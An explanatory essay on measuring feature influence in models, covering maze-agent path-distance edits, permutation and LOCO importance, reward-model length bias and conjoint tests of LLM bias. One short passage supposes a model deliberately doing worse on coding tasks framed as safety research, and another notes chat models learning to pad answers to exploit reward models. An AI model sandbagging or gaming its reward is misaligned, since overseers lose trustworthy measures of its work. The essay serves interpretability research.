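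Grietzer suspects that the feature would have a clearer effect on the network's action scores near the decision square than on whether the agent reached the cheese. This is plausible because the scores measure how strongly the network favours each move, without the randomness of a single run.

### Testing whether the loss is zero

The likelihood-ratio test is the standard way to decide whether a feature adds anything to a logistic regression without a penalty. It compares how probable the recorded outcomes are under the regression fitted with the feature and the one fitted without it. But it assumes that the regression's formula is right, so researchers have looked for tests that also work with flexible models.

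An ordinary *t*-test on the difference in loss fails when the dropped feature is irrelevant, which is the case it is meant to detect. The two models then make nearly the same predictions as the sample size *n* grows, so the difference and its variance both shrink to zero and the usual normal approximation breaks down. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the confidence interval by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, which keeps it valid but makes small effects harder to detect. Another remedy is to refit the smaller model on independent data, which also reduces power.

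Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, note that simpler tests can be valid even in small samples. For example, the sign test counts the held-out cases on which the full model has the lower loss. But the cases used for testing can't also be used to fit the models.

*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids that split. The researcher makes two artificial versions of the feature. For path distance, the first would be a prediction from the other distances plus a randomly chosen prediction error. The second would be made the same way, but its prediction would also use whether the agent reached the cheese. If path distance carries extra information about the outcome, the second version should give better predictions when substituted into the fitted model; otherwise,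 the two should work equally well. The guarantee is exact only if the researcher knows the average value of the feature given the others, rather than estimating it.

### Shuffling a feature

Refitting a large model for every feature can be slow. A popular shortcut, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is to keep the fitted model, shuffle one feature's values among the cases, and measure how much worse the predictions become. For a linear regression, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that the expected rise in average squared error is

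$$2\beta_j^2 s_j^2$$

Correlation with other features doesn't appear in this formula, because the other coefficients stay fixed. Shuffling would therefore not lower path distance's score for being correlated with other features, but the score would mainly restate the size of the coefficient.

Shuffling also creates impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch point out that, after shuffling, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status would have to make predictions for pregnant men. In the maze data, shuffling could combine a path distance of three steps with a straight-line distance of fifteen squares, although no path can be shorter than the straight line between its ends. A model's predictions for such cases depend on how it extrapolates.

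Hooker and Mentch tested this with simulated data in which five of ten features had equal effects. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, shuffling made those two look more important than the other three in random forests and neural networks. Shuffling ranked all five equally in linear regressions, which extrapolated correctly because the true relationship was linear.

A feature can even get a high importance score when it is unrelated to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose prediction is the difference between two identical features, neither of which is related to the outcome. The prediction is always zero, and the average squared error is 1. Shuffling one feature makes the two differ, which raises the error to 3.

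Conditional shuffling keeps the inputs realistic. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) predict a feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. After this shuffling, cheese that is far away in a straight line still has a long path.

However, conditional shuffling again gives a feature a lower score when it is correlated with the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that half the rise in squared error under ideal conditional shuffling equals the quantity that LOCO estimates. LOCO needs a good model without the feature, while conditional shuffling needs a good model of the feature itself.

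### Correcting for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman's simplest correction divides the loss from dropping a feature by the variance in that feature that the others don't explain. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient, βⱼ², whatever the correlation. For the two distances to the cheese, it would multiply the losses by about 4.65, turning 0.5 and 0.7 points into about 2.3 and 3.3. This is only an illustration, because the formula is for squared error. The standard errors would grow by the same factor, so the corrected losses would be no easier to distinguish from zero. They would also be hard to compare for the same reason as the maze coefficients, because a squared coefficient still depends on scale and on the other features.

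In nonlinear models, dividing in this way only partly removes the effect of correlation. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed a stronger correction, which estimates what the loss would be if the feature were independent of the others. It averages the model's predictions over every combination of values, including combinations that never occur, so it has the same extrapolation problem as shuffling. It is also more sensitive to errors in the fitted model. Halving the model's error roughly halves the bias of this estimate, but cuts the bias of the ordinary LOCO estimate to about a quarter.

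In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the outcome depended only on a feature *W*, but another feature was almost exactly 3*W*². Most combinations of the two never occurred, and the stronger correction badly underestimated the importance of *W*. They call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" and recommend the simple division.

A later proposal, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), transforms the features into independent ones before measuring importance. In its simulations with a correlation of 0.8, it recovered the importance of correlated features that LOCO underestimated. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that it can give importance to irrelevant features, because the transformation mixes them with relevant ones.

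They also question whether the discount is always a distortion. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price, so someone deciding whether to collect both might want a measure that discounts the overlap. Likewise, LOCO correctly shows that someone who already knows the other two distances gains little by measuring path distance. The discount misleads a researcher who takes it to mean that path distance has little influence on the agent.

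### Hidden causes and successful proxies

LOCO can understate or overstate a feature's influence on the agent. Dropping an influential feature may cause almost no loss because another feature replaces it, and the two distances to the cheese can nearly replace each other in this way. Dropping a feature with no influence can still cause a large loss if it stands in for a cause that is missing from the regression.

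Suppose the agent responds only to the number of turns on the way to the cheese, and path distance has a correlation of 0.9 with that number. If a researcher doesn't measure turns, a linear regression on path distance alone will account for 81% of the variation that turns explain, and dropping path distance would lose all of it. If the regression included turns in the right form, dropping path distance would not reduce the variation explained in a large sample.

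The same problem weakens an argument that straight-line distance influences the agent. Mini and colleagues note that dropping it reduces accuracy about as much as dropping path distance, which they are confident influences the agent. But the agent might respond to a third quantity that the two distances measure equally well but imperfectly. If their errors were independent and the distances had a correlation of 0.886, a linear regression would give each a coefficient about half the size of the third quantity's effect. Dropping either would reduce accuracy by the same amount, although the agent responds to neither distance itself. Similar losses in accuracy show that the regression can compensate about equally well for the loss of either distance, which is expected when the two have similar coefficients and are strongly correlated.

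Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all possible sets of other features, don't solve the problem. If the outcome depends only on *x*₁, and *x*₂ has a correlation of 0.6 with *x*₁, then *x*₂ gets 18% of the credit. This is the average of the 36% of the variation it explains alone and the 0% it adds once *x*₁ is included. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue that this is not an error if the aim is to divide up shared predictive information. But it would be an error to conclude that changing *x*₂ changes the outcome.

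A more flexible model can at least reduce the mistakes that come from a wrong formula. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran simulations with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from a table of examples without further training. On average, these models recovered the order and relative size of conditional importances better than boosted decision trees did. Researchers could use such a model to test whether straight-line distance still helps to predict the maze agent's success when path distance can have a curved effect.

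### The regression is not the network

Mini and colleagues dropped path distance by removing one column from the regression's data table, after the agent had made its choices using images that contained every wall. The loss in accuracy therefore measures how much worse the researchers' predictions are without path distance, not how the agent would behave without information about it.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant" in *Null importance*. A feature is irrelevant to prediction if the best model without it has as low a loss as the best model with it. Whether this holds depends on the distribution of cases, the kinds of model allowed and the choice of loss. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it, with all other inputs fixed, never changes a given function's output. A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to different values never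 changes the distribution of the outcome.

LOCO addresses the first meaning. A variable can also be functionally irrelevant to the researchers' regression without being irrelevant to the network. Setting the coefficient of path distance to zero stops the regression's output from changing with path distance, but this only alters a formula with four or fewer numbers and leaves the network's 3.5 million parameters unchanged.

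Removing information from a network requires a different experiment from dropping a variable from a regression. Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how its predictions changed, without retraining it. Retraining would have answered another question. For example, training a new maze agent on images with the walls hidden would show whether an agent can learn to reach the cheese without seeing them, but not whether the original agent uses the walls to choose its path.

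## Changing one feature while holding the others fixed

To find out whether path distance influences the agent, a researcher has to change the maze and run the network again. An intervention on an input feature is an edit to the input that gives the feature a chosen value. The other relevant features have to stay fixed, because otherwise a change in any of them could be responsible for a different decision.

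This is simple when the features are themselves the model's inputs. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, consider a model that predicts the probability of an outcome *y* from yes-or-no features. For a single case, they define the effect of feature *x*ᵢ as

$$P(y \mid x_i=1,\,x') - P(y \mid x_i=0,\,x')$$

where *x*′ stands for the values of all the other features. Like the effects that Janzing and colleagues study, this is an effect on the model's output, which need not match any effect in the outside world.

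Cheng and colleagues also average the effect over a dataset, which can hide effects that cancel. If a longer path made an agent 30 percentage points less likely to choose the cheese in half the mazes and 30 percentage points more likely in the other half, the average effect would be zero.

The maze agent's inputs are pixel colours, so a researcher can change the path distance only by drawing a different maze. That maze has to match the original in the other relevant features, and whether such a maze exists depends on the geometry of the grid.

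### Which distances can change alone

Suppose the cheese is three squares to the right of the decision square and four squares above it. The straight-line distance is

$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$$

The mouse can't move diagonally, so the shortest possible path has 3 + 4 = 7 steps. If walls force the mouse to go up eight squares, right three and down four, the path has 15 steps. The cheese and the corner haven't moved, so every straight-line distance between the landmarks is unchanged.

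With enough room in the maze, the path can have any odd number of steps from seven up. It can't have an even number, because each step changes the sum of the mouse's coordinates by one, and the two squares' sums differ by seven. It also can't have fewer than seven steps, and no edit to the walls can make a path shorter than the straight line. A researcher can therefore test how the agent responds to nearby cheese at the end of a long path, but not to distant cheese at the end of a short one.

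The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on tests of this kind. A variable directly causes another, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else in the set stays fixed. The test works best when the variables are independently fixable, meaning that each can take any of its values regardless of the others' values. Path distance and straight-line distance only partly meet this requirement.

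Nobody can change one of the three path distances while holding the other two fixed, because the distance from the cheese to the corner is the sum of the two distances from the decision square. For example, adding eight steps to the path from the decision square to the cheese must change at least one of the other distances. Taken literally, Woodward's test therefore implies that none of the three can directly cause the agent's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether variables related in this way belong in the same causal model. For the maze, the simplest solution is to leave out the sum and ask only about the two distances from the decision square.

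Changing only the straight-line distance to the cheese is possible, but it is harder than changing the path because it means moving the cheese, which usually changes the cheese's distance to the corner too. In these two mazes, the decision square is at (0, 0), the corner is at (10, 10), and the path to the corner runs right along the bottom and then up. The mazes differ in only one of the main regression's three features, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

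| | Cheese at (4, 2) | Cheese at (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Route from decision square to cheese | Up 4, right 4, down 2 | Up 10 |
| Path distance, decision square to cheese | 10 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | 10 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 4.5 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance, cheese to nearest square of 5×5 region | 4.5 | 6 |
| Turns on the way to the cheese | 2 | 0 |

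The first move is also comparable, since up leads to the cheese and right leads to the corner in both mazes. But in the second maze, the cheese is farther from the 5×5 region and the route has fewer turns. If the agent chose differently in the two mazes, the researcher would need more edits to rule out these differences as the cause.

### Several ways to make the same change

The mouse could also take a different 15-step detour to the same square: up two squares, left two, up two, right two, up two, right three and down two. This route has six turns, compared with two for the first detour and one for a 7-step path that goes up and then right. An agent that disliked turns and ignored length would avoid the winding detour much more than the simple one, although both have a path distance of 15.

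Spirtes and Scheines describe the general form of this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. A manipulation is ambiguous if setting a variable to a value does not fix the values of the underlying variables that determine it. In their simplified example, total cholesterol depends on HDL cholesterol, which prevents heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
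|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the rate of heart disease is about 48%. A drug that brings everyone's total cholesterol to a medium level could cut that rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol it changes. A randomised trial of one drug would measure that drug's effect correctly, but no one could tell from the results that another way of reaching the same total has the opposite effect.

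In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total. Both ways of reaching a medium total then give a 30% chance of heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. A researcher can run the corresponding test in the maze by lengthening the path to 15 steps in several ways. If the agent's choice changes by the same amount each time, path distance is a good description of what influences it. If the winding detour has a much larger effect, the researcher should look at turns.

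### The maze edits

Peli Grietzer reports that the team edited many mazes by hand. When they added steps between the decision square and the cheese without changing any of the straight-line distances, the agent "reliably" became less likely to move towards the cheese.

These edits are better evidence that path distance influences the network's behaviour than the regression's coefficient of −0.577 or its half-point loss of accuracy without path distance. A regression can attribute the effect of straight-line distance to path distance, but the edits changed path distance while keeping straight-line distance fixed. They therefore rule out the most serious rival explanation of the regression's result, though they don't distinguish path distance from other features that change with the walls, such as the number of turns.

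However, Grietzer calls this experience extensive but non-rigorous, and gives neither the number of edits nor the size of the effect. The people who drew the mazes also knew which result they expected, and may have drawn mazes that made it more likely. A program could avoid this by adding detours to a few hundred randomly chosen mazes and recording the agent's probabilities before and after. The network computes those probabilities exactly, so the only uncertainty would be whether the chosen mazes were typical. Even ten random mazes would be informative, because if a detour were equally likely to raise or lower the probability, the chance of it lowering the probability in all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

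The evidence for the other two features is less clear. Grietzer says the team also had extensive experience with edits to the cheese's distance from the corner, but the post's only example is the longer path. Results for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese were "mixed and limited", because such mazes were harder to make. The pair of mazes in the table had to meet many conditions, which helps explain the difficulty. The team was confident that path distance influences the agent, but only weakly believed that straight-line distance to the cheese has an influence of its own.

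In all these edits, the team measured the agent's first move from the decision square, not how often it reached the cheese, so random errors accumulating over longer paths could not affect the result. Such errors could strongly affect a regression on whether the agent reached the cheese. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of its steps and never recovers. Whatever it represents, it completes a 10-step path 82% of the time and a 40-step path 45% of the time. Its log-odds of success fall from 1.50 to −0.22, or about 0.057 per step. If path distances had a standard deviation of ten steps, the standardised coefficient would be about −0.57, almost the same as the real agent's −0.577. The close match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, and the real agent can turn back after a mistake. Still, a coefficient of that size need not mean that the agent takes path length into account when it chooses where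 to go. Measuring the first move avoids this problem because the hypothetical agent would take the correct first step 98% of the time on either path.

### Editing text

In a maze, a researcher can move one wall and leave every other square alone. Text is harder to edit cleanly because making an answer longer, for example, may also add information or change the tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls such ideal edits intractable for text and approximates them with a language model's rewrites.

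Much of this work concerns reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training. If a reward model favours long responses regardless of their quality, the chat model learns to pad its answers. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee train reward models on pairs of responses that differ in length but have similar content. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) estimate how much a reward model's score would change if a response became longer and nothing else about it changed.

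The naive method sorts existing responses into long and short and takes the difference between their average scores. This has the same weakness as a regression on one feature. If long responses also tend to be more helpful, a reward model that scores responses only on helpfulness will seem to reward length.

A better method is to have a language model rewrite each response. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make short answers longer and long answers shorter, and to change nothing else. If GPT-4o had changed only the length, the difference in score between the original and the rewrite would be the effect of length. But it also removed stray formatting code when it shortened film reviews, and its rewrites of all kinds had neater formatting and a slightly more formal tone. A reward model may score a rewrite higher because of these changes alone.

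Their solution is to have GPT-4o lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result. The researcher compares these two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Both have GPT-4o's style, so style should no longer affect the comparison. In one randomly selected example, the answer lists the advantages of solid-state drives, a type of computer storage.

| Version of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
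| Original, short | 0.134 |
| Rewritten to be longer | 0.174 |
| Rewritten again to be short | 0.163 |

Length raises the score by an estimated 0.040 with a single rewrite, but by only 0.010 with a double rewrite. By the second estimate, about three-quarters of the apparent effect came from other changes GPT-4o made. Those changes vary from one rewrite to the next, so the method averages over thousands of answers.

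The averaging works under two assumptions. The first is that the score is a sum,

$$R = g(w, z) + h(\xi)$$

where *w* is the attribute under study, *z* is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything that rewriting may change by accident, such as the formatting. For a short original, the single rewrite gives

$$g(1,z) - g(0,z) + h(\xi_1) - h(\xi_0)$$

where ξ₀ belongs to the original and ξ₁ to the longer rewrite. The first two terms are the effect of length, and the last two are the error. The double rewrite replaces *h*(ξ₀) with *h*(ξ₂), the contribution from the second rewrite. The second assumption is that accidental changes follow the same distribution in every rewrite. In that case *h*(ξ₁) and *h*(ξ₂) are equal on average, and the error disappears.

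Either assumption can fail. If headings raise a reward model's score only in long answers, the score is not a simple sum. If GPT-4o adds headings when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the method counts the effect of headings as an effect of length.

A rewrite can also go wrong if the attribute doesn't fit the text. In one dataset, Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of chatbot answers. One answer had the label "negative" even though it recommended bouillabaisse as a great seafood soup. The positive rewrite called the soup wonderful and scored about the same as the original. The second rewrite, back to negative, called it a disappointing example of a seafood soup, and the score fell by half. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of sentiment of 0.002, while comparing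 the two rewrites gives 0.052. The larger estimate is weak evidence about the original answer, because it depends on a complaint that the original didn't contain. The researchers recommend reading samples of the rewrites to find such cases.

Manipulations of text can also be ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. GPT-4o can lengthen an answer by adding useful detail or by making the same points in more words, and a good reward model should score the two differently. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly determines which attribute they are studying. For instance, asking for a more helpful answer differs from asking for a more helpful answer with additional relevant information.

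To check the method, they needed a case where they knew the true effect. They used a sentiment classifier for film reviews that is so accurate that a review's length should have almost no effect on its score. They built eleven datasets of about 9,000 reviews each from a collection of film reviews. In the first, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. The share of long reviews rose among the positive reviews and fell among the negative ones with each dataset, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

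If *p* is the share of positive reviews that are long, the naive estimate for a classifier that ignores length is

$$(2p-1)\,(S_{\text{pos}} - S_{\text{neg}})$$

where *S*<sub>pos</sub> and *S*<sub>neg</sub> are its average scores for positive and negative reviews. At *p* = 0.5 the estimate is zero, as it should be. At *p* = 0.75 it is half the difference between positive and negative reviews, and at *p* = 1 it is the whole difference. In the experiment, the naive estimate became large as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

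A second test used 5,148 responses to measure how helpfulness affects the scores of a real reward model, ArmoRM. The true effect was unknown, but it should not depend on how the researchers select the responses. When they selected responses so that helpful ones were more likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

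The choice of method also changed the estimates of length bias in real reward models. For one popular model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive estimate was clearly larger than the double-rewrite estimate, so earlier reports may have exaggerated the problem. The double rewrite also indicated that a second model, built to correct the first one's biases, no longer had the remaining length bias but now penalised complex responses.

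However, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that length bias persisted.

Researchers who write their own prompts can sometimes vary one feature as they write them, which avoids rewriting prompts later. For example, they could give a model matched coding tasks and vary only whether the prompt presents the work as safety research. If the model did worse under that description, that would be evidence that the description influenced its work. If it also did worse on tasks about which it expressed ethical doubts, that would be only an association, because the researchers did not vary the doubts.

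### How the choice of edit can change the verdict

Even careful edits to the same kind of input can lead to opposite conclusions, as a long-running dispute about image classifiers shows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks, then the standard type of network for images, recognise objects by their shape or by their texture. In ordinary photographs the two go together, since an animal with the shape of a cat also has the fur of a cat. They separated shape from texture with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

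They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images and showed them to people and to networks. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. For the cat with elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. The conclusion that these networks are biased towards texture became very influential.

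Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the edits changed more than texture. The repainting carried over colours and small pieces of shape from the texture image. It also covered the background, so texture filled most of the picture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* had already shown that this matters.

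In that 2022 paper, the researchers replaced the background of each cue-conflict image with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned. It also rose with object size, because a larger object has more surface relative to its outline.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid of patches and shuffling them, using a 3×3 grid for overall shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing away fine detail with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The test used 800 photographs in 16 categories, and twenty people took part for comparison.

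| Edit | Accuracy kept by people | By ResNet-50, basic training | By ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape disrupted | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture weakened | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

On this evidence, ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, though much less so with modern training. But the two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A network can always classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, yet lose no accuracy when texture is removed. For example, a network could give two points to the category that matches the texture and one point to the category that matches the shape, then pick the category with the most points. It would classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but it would still classify a cat with no texture as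 a cat, because one point is more than zero.

The edits in the newer study were also unequal in strength. In a check on 800 images, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, by the study's measure, while shuffling patches in a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits leave some of each cue behind and may introduce such artefacts.

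The comparison between networks is more secure, because every network was tested on the same edited images. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted, without changing the architecture, so a weakness that had seemed built into the architecture depended largely on training. Burgert and colleagues note, however, that some training methods already hide or alter parts of images, so a network may do well on shuffled patches because it was trained on similar damage.

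## Randomising the inputs

A researcher who changes one feature at a time has to build a matching input for every comparison. The researcher can instead set many features at random, independently of one another, so that differences in the other features average out. An ordinary regression of the network's choices on the features then estimates how much each feature influences those choices.

Suppose a feature *x* is either 0 or 1, *z* stands for everything else about the input, and *f*(*x*, *z*) is the probability that the network makes a certain choice. A linear regression on *x* alone gives the difference between the average probabilities in the two groups:

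$$E[f(1,z)\mid x=1]-E[f(0,z)\mid x=0]$$

If the researcher sets *x* by tossing a coin, *z* has the same distribution in both groups, so this difference equals

$$E[f(1,z)-f(0,z)]$$

That is the average effect of changing *x* and leaving the rest of the input alone. This holds for any function *f*, even if the researcher hasn't measured or even thought of the other features. In the earlier example of an agent that liked distant cheese but disliked long paths, the coefficient on straight-line distance was β₁ + *r*β₂. Independent assignment makes *r* zero, so the coefficient becomes β₁, the true effect.

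In a logistic regression, the coefficient of such a feature has the same sign as the average effect, but its size still depends on which other features are in the regression.

The argument needs four premises:

- *Independent assignment*: a feature's value gives no information about the rest of the input.
- *Every combination possible*: each value of the feature can occur with every arrangement of the rest.
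- *One way to set each value*: two inputs with the same value don't differ in how they came to have it.
- *Nothing else changes*: setting the feature alters nothing else that affects the choice.

### Why random mazes are not enough

The maze study began with 10,000 random mazes, but it did not randomise the distances separately, because each maze's layout determined them. The path and straight-line distances to the cheese both depend on where the cheese is, so they are correlated.

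Geometry alone can produce a stronger correlation between the two distances than the 0.886 found in the real mazes. If the decision square were in one corner of a large, open, square area, and the cheese were equally likely to be anywhere in that area, the correlation would be about 0.98. The correlation in the real mazes is lower partly because walls lengthen some paths more than others.

Discarding mazes can add further correlations. If someone tosses two independent coins and throws away every result with two tails, the coins are correlated in the remaining results, because the second is always heads when the first is tails. The maze team kept only mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, and both conditions depend on the same positions as the distances.

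A researcher could instead choose the distances first and search for mazes that have them. For example, the cheese could be 5 or 13 squares from the decision square in a straight line, and 19 or 29 steps away along the path. All four combinations are possible, and using equal numbers of each would make the two distances uncorrelated. The design could not include a path of 9 steps, because it would be too short to reach cheese 13 squares away.

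Even these mazes would not meet every premise. The researcher would also have to balance the distances to the corner. A 29-step path usually has more turns than a 19-step one, so the regression would estimate the effect of a longer path together with whatever else the maze-drawing program changes to lengthen it, including the number of turns.

### Conjoint experiments

Social scientists run conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose attributes a computer has drawn at random. Marketing researchers have used such experiments since the 1970s. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out which causal effects these experiments measure.

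In one of their examples, 311 people compared pairs of imaginary candidates for US president. Each candidate had eight attributes, such as religion, profession and age. Six attributes had six possible values and two had two, which makes

$$6^6\times 2^2 = 186{,}624$$

possible candidates. The respondents rated only 3,466 of them, so few candidates had an exact match who differed in a single attribute. Randomisation makes exact matches unnecessary. To estimate the effect of military service, the researcher subtracts the average rating of candidates without it from the average rating of candidates with it.

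Hainmueller and colleagues call the result the average marginal component effect. In principle, one could take a candidate and an opponent, change only the candidate's military service, record the change in the probability of being chosen, then repeat this for every other combination of attributes and average the changes. Nobody can do this with real respondents, but Hainmueller and colleagues prove that a simple regression estimates the same number without bias.

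Their proof also requires that earlier questions don't affect later answers and that the order of the options doesn't matter. A researcher can easily meet the first condition with a language model by asking each question in a new conversation, but the order of the options often does affect the model's answers.

Some combinations of attributes make no sense. One experiment on immigration, for example, excluded doctors without a college education. The regression then has to compare professions among immigrants with the same level of education, and can't estimate the effect of being a doctor for people who never went to college.

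The average effect also depends on how the other attributes are distributed. A longer path might make an agent 40 percentage points less likely to choose cheese near the corner but have no effect on its choice of other cheese. For the same agent, the average effect would then be a drop of 20 points if half the mazes had cheese near the corner, and 4 points if a tenth did.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science journals made every value of an attribute equally likely. One such study estimated that being a woman had almost no effect for candidates for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed its data, giving more weight to profiles that resembled real members of Congress, and found that being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans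 and an advantage for Democrats.

The same caution applies to balanced mazes. They would give a better estimate of the average effect of path distance in those mazes, but the average effect in ordinary mazes could be different.

### Hotels and job applicants

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on language models in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* They asked twelve models, most of them small or now several generations old, to recommend one of five imaginary hotels. They randomised each hotel's attributes and its place in the list, and gave each model 3,024 choices. The table shows the average effect of each attribute on the chance that a model recommended the hotel.

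| Attribute | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Many reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

These effect sizes are easier to interpret than the maze coefficients, because they are changes in the same probability and the attributes are uncorrelated. But they still depend on the attribute values the researchers chose. A wider range of prices would probably have given price a larger effect, so the table doesn't establish that ratings generally influence the models more than price does.

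The first hotel in the list had a small advantage, worth about $12 a night. Because Baig and colleagues randomised the order, the advantage could not bias the other estimates. If they had always listed the cheapest hotel first, part of the apparent effect of price would have been an effect of position.

A researcher can also use every combination of attributes instead of drawing combinations at random. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) combined the attributes of freelance programmers into 10,800 profiles and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 pairs on how likely the freelancer was to be hired. The largest penalties were for too little experience and no previous work on the platform.

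One attribute, the freelancer's reputation, could not vary freely. The profiles showed it through the number of completed projects, the average rating and the presence of a badge, but a freelancer with no projects can't have a rating or a badge. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used five fixed combinations of these signals. Their regression estimates the effect of replacing one combination with another, but can't fully separate the effects of the three signals.

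Names raise a different difficulty, because the same ethnicity can be signalled in many ways. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and attached names that suggested different races and genders to the same applications. A name can also suggest a social class, and the study can't separate that from race. It therefore estimates the effects of the names themselves, much as an estimate from the maze would measure the effect of particular detours.

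None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. However, when Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some of the hiring requests, Black applicants seemed to do worse, with a raw difference of −0.32. This happened because names were not assigned independently of application quality in that subset. The applications with Black names were weaker, rated 2.96 on average under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. Once the researchers separated race from application quality, the difference shrank to −0.01.

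The same study found an advantage to varying several attributes together. When the models ranked four applications that differed only in the name, only in a hobby or only in the neighbourhood, they always declared a tie. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the quality of the applications varied too, they described it that way only 2% of the time and no longer declared ties. An edit that changes only one attribute can therefore be uninformative if a model sees both versions side by side.

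### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true effects in any of these studies. But in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) knew them because they had trained the preferences into the models.

They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. For example, Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each decision differed in five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The agent preferred the option with the higher total

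$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i* and *o*ᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that attributes in different units are comparable.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in total. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then asked each model to make 50 new choices for each agent, and fitted a logistic regression to predict these choices from the differences between the two options. The estimated weights correlated with the instilled weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

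The paper does not describe how the researchers generated the options, so it is unclear whether this counts as a randomised experiment. In its example, the more powerful of two vacuum cleaners is also the quieter one, which suggests that the attributes did not follow the usual trade-offs. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and drew each value uniformly from a fixed range. If the original study did the same, with a separate draw for each attribute, it met the premises of independent assignment and possible combinations. The other two premises are easy to accept here, because each attribute is one number in a short list and can change without changing anything else in the prompt.

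The correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 test two things at once: how well the models learned the weights, and how well the regression estimated what they had learned. If the errors of estimation are unrelated to the instilled weights, then

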